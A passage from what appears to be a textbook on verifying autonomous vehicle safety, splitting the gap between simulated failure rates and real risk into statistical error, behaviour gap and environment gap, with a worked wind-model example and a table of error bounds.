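Both simulation and propagation verify a model. He and colleagues split the difference between the observed failure rate and the real risk into three parts:

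real risk ≤ observed failure rate + statistical error + behaviour gap + environment gap.

The statistical error is the difference between the failure rate in the finished runs and the true failure rate in the simulator. The behaviour gap is the change in that true rate when the real vehicle replaces the simulated one in the simulated environment. The environment gap is the further change when the real environment replaces the simulated one. The inequality holds because the real risk equals the observed rate plus these three differences, and no difference can exceed its absolute value.

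In the running example, suppose the simulator uses wind with a standard deviation of 0.2, but the real standard deviation is 0.22. The real failure probability is then about 0.00069 instead of 0.00012. The table assumes a perfect model of the vehicle.

| Simulated runs | Statistical error at 95% confidence | Environment gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 0.000012 | 0.00057 |
| 320 million | 0.0000012 | 0.00057 |

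The larger study gives a much narrower interval around the same wrong value. Calculating the state distribution exactly would remove the statistical error but not the error from modeling the environment incorrectly. Errors in the vehicle model would also remain. If the real steering corrected only 45% of the offset at each step instead of 50%, the failure probability would about double, even if the wind model were correct.

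He and colleagues suggest bounding the statistical error with the central limit theorem. That is unsound for rare failures, but the Clopper-Pearson interval can replace it. The behaviour and environment gaps are harder to address. For the behaviour gap, they propose comparing the simulated system with the real one and correcting the simulator where the two differ most. For the environment gap, they propose estimating how much more or less likely each scenario is in reality than in the simulator. This is difficult when a scenario has many variables, and impossible for scenarios that the simulator never produces.

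He and colleagues also propose proving some scenarios safe and sampling only the rest. This reduces the environment gap as well as the number of runs, because misjudging how often a scenario occurs does not matter if the vehicle is safe in it. The proof still depends on an accurate model of how the vehicle behaves.

For the remaining scenarios, the environment gap can be as large as the total variation distance between the real and simulated distributions. Unless more is known about where failures occur, certifying a risk below one in a million therefore requires showing that this distance is also below one in a million. Showing this from real data alone would take at least roughly a million recorded trips, about as many as testing the vehicle directly on the road.
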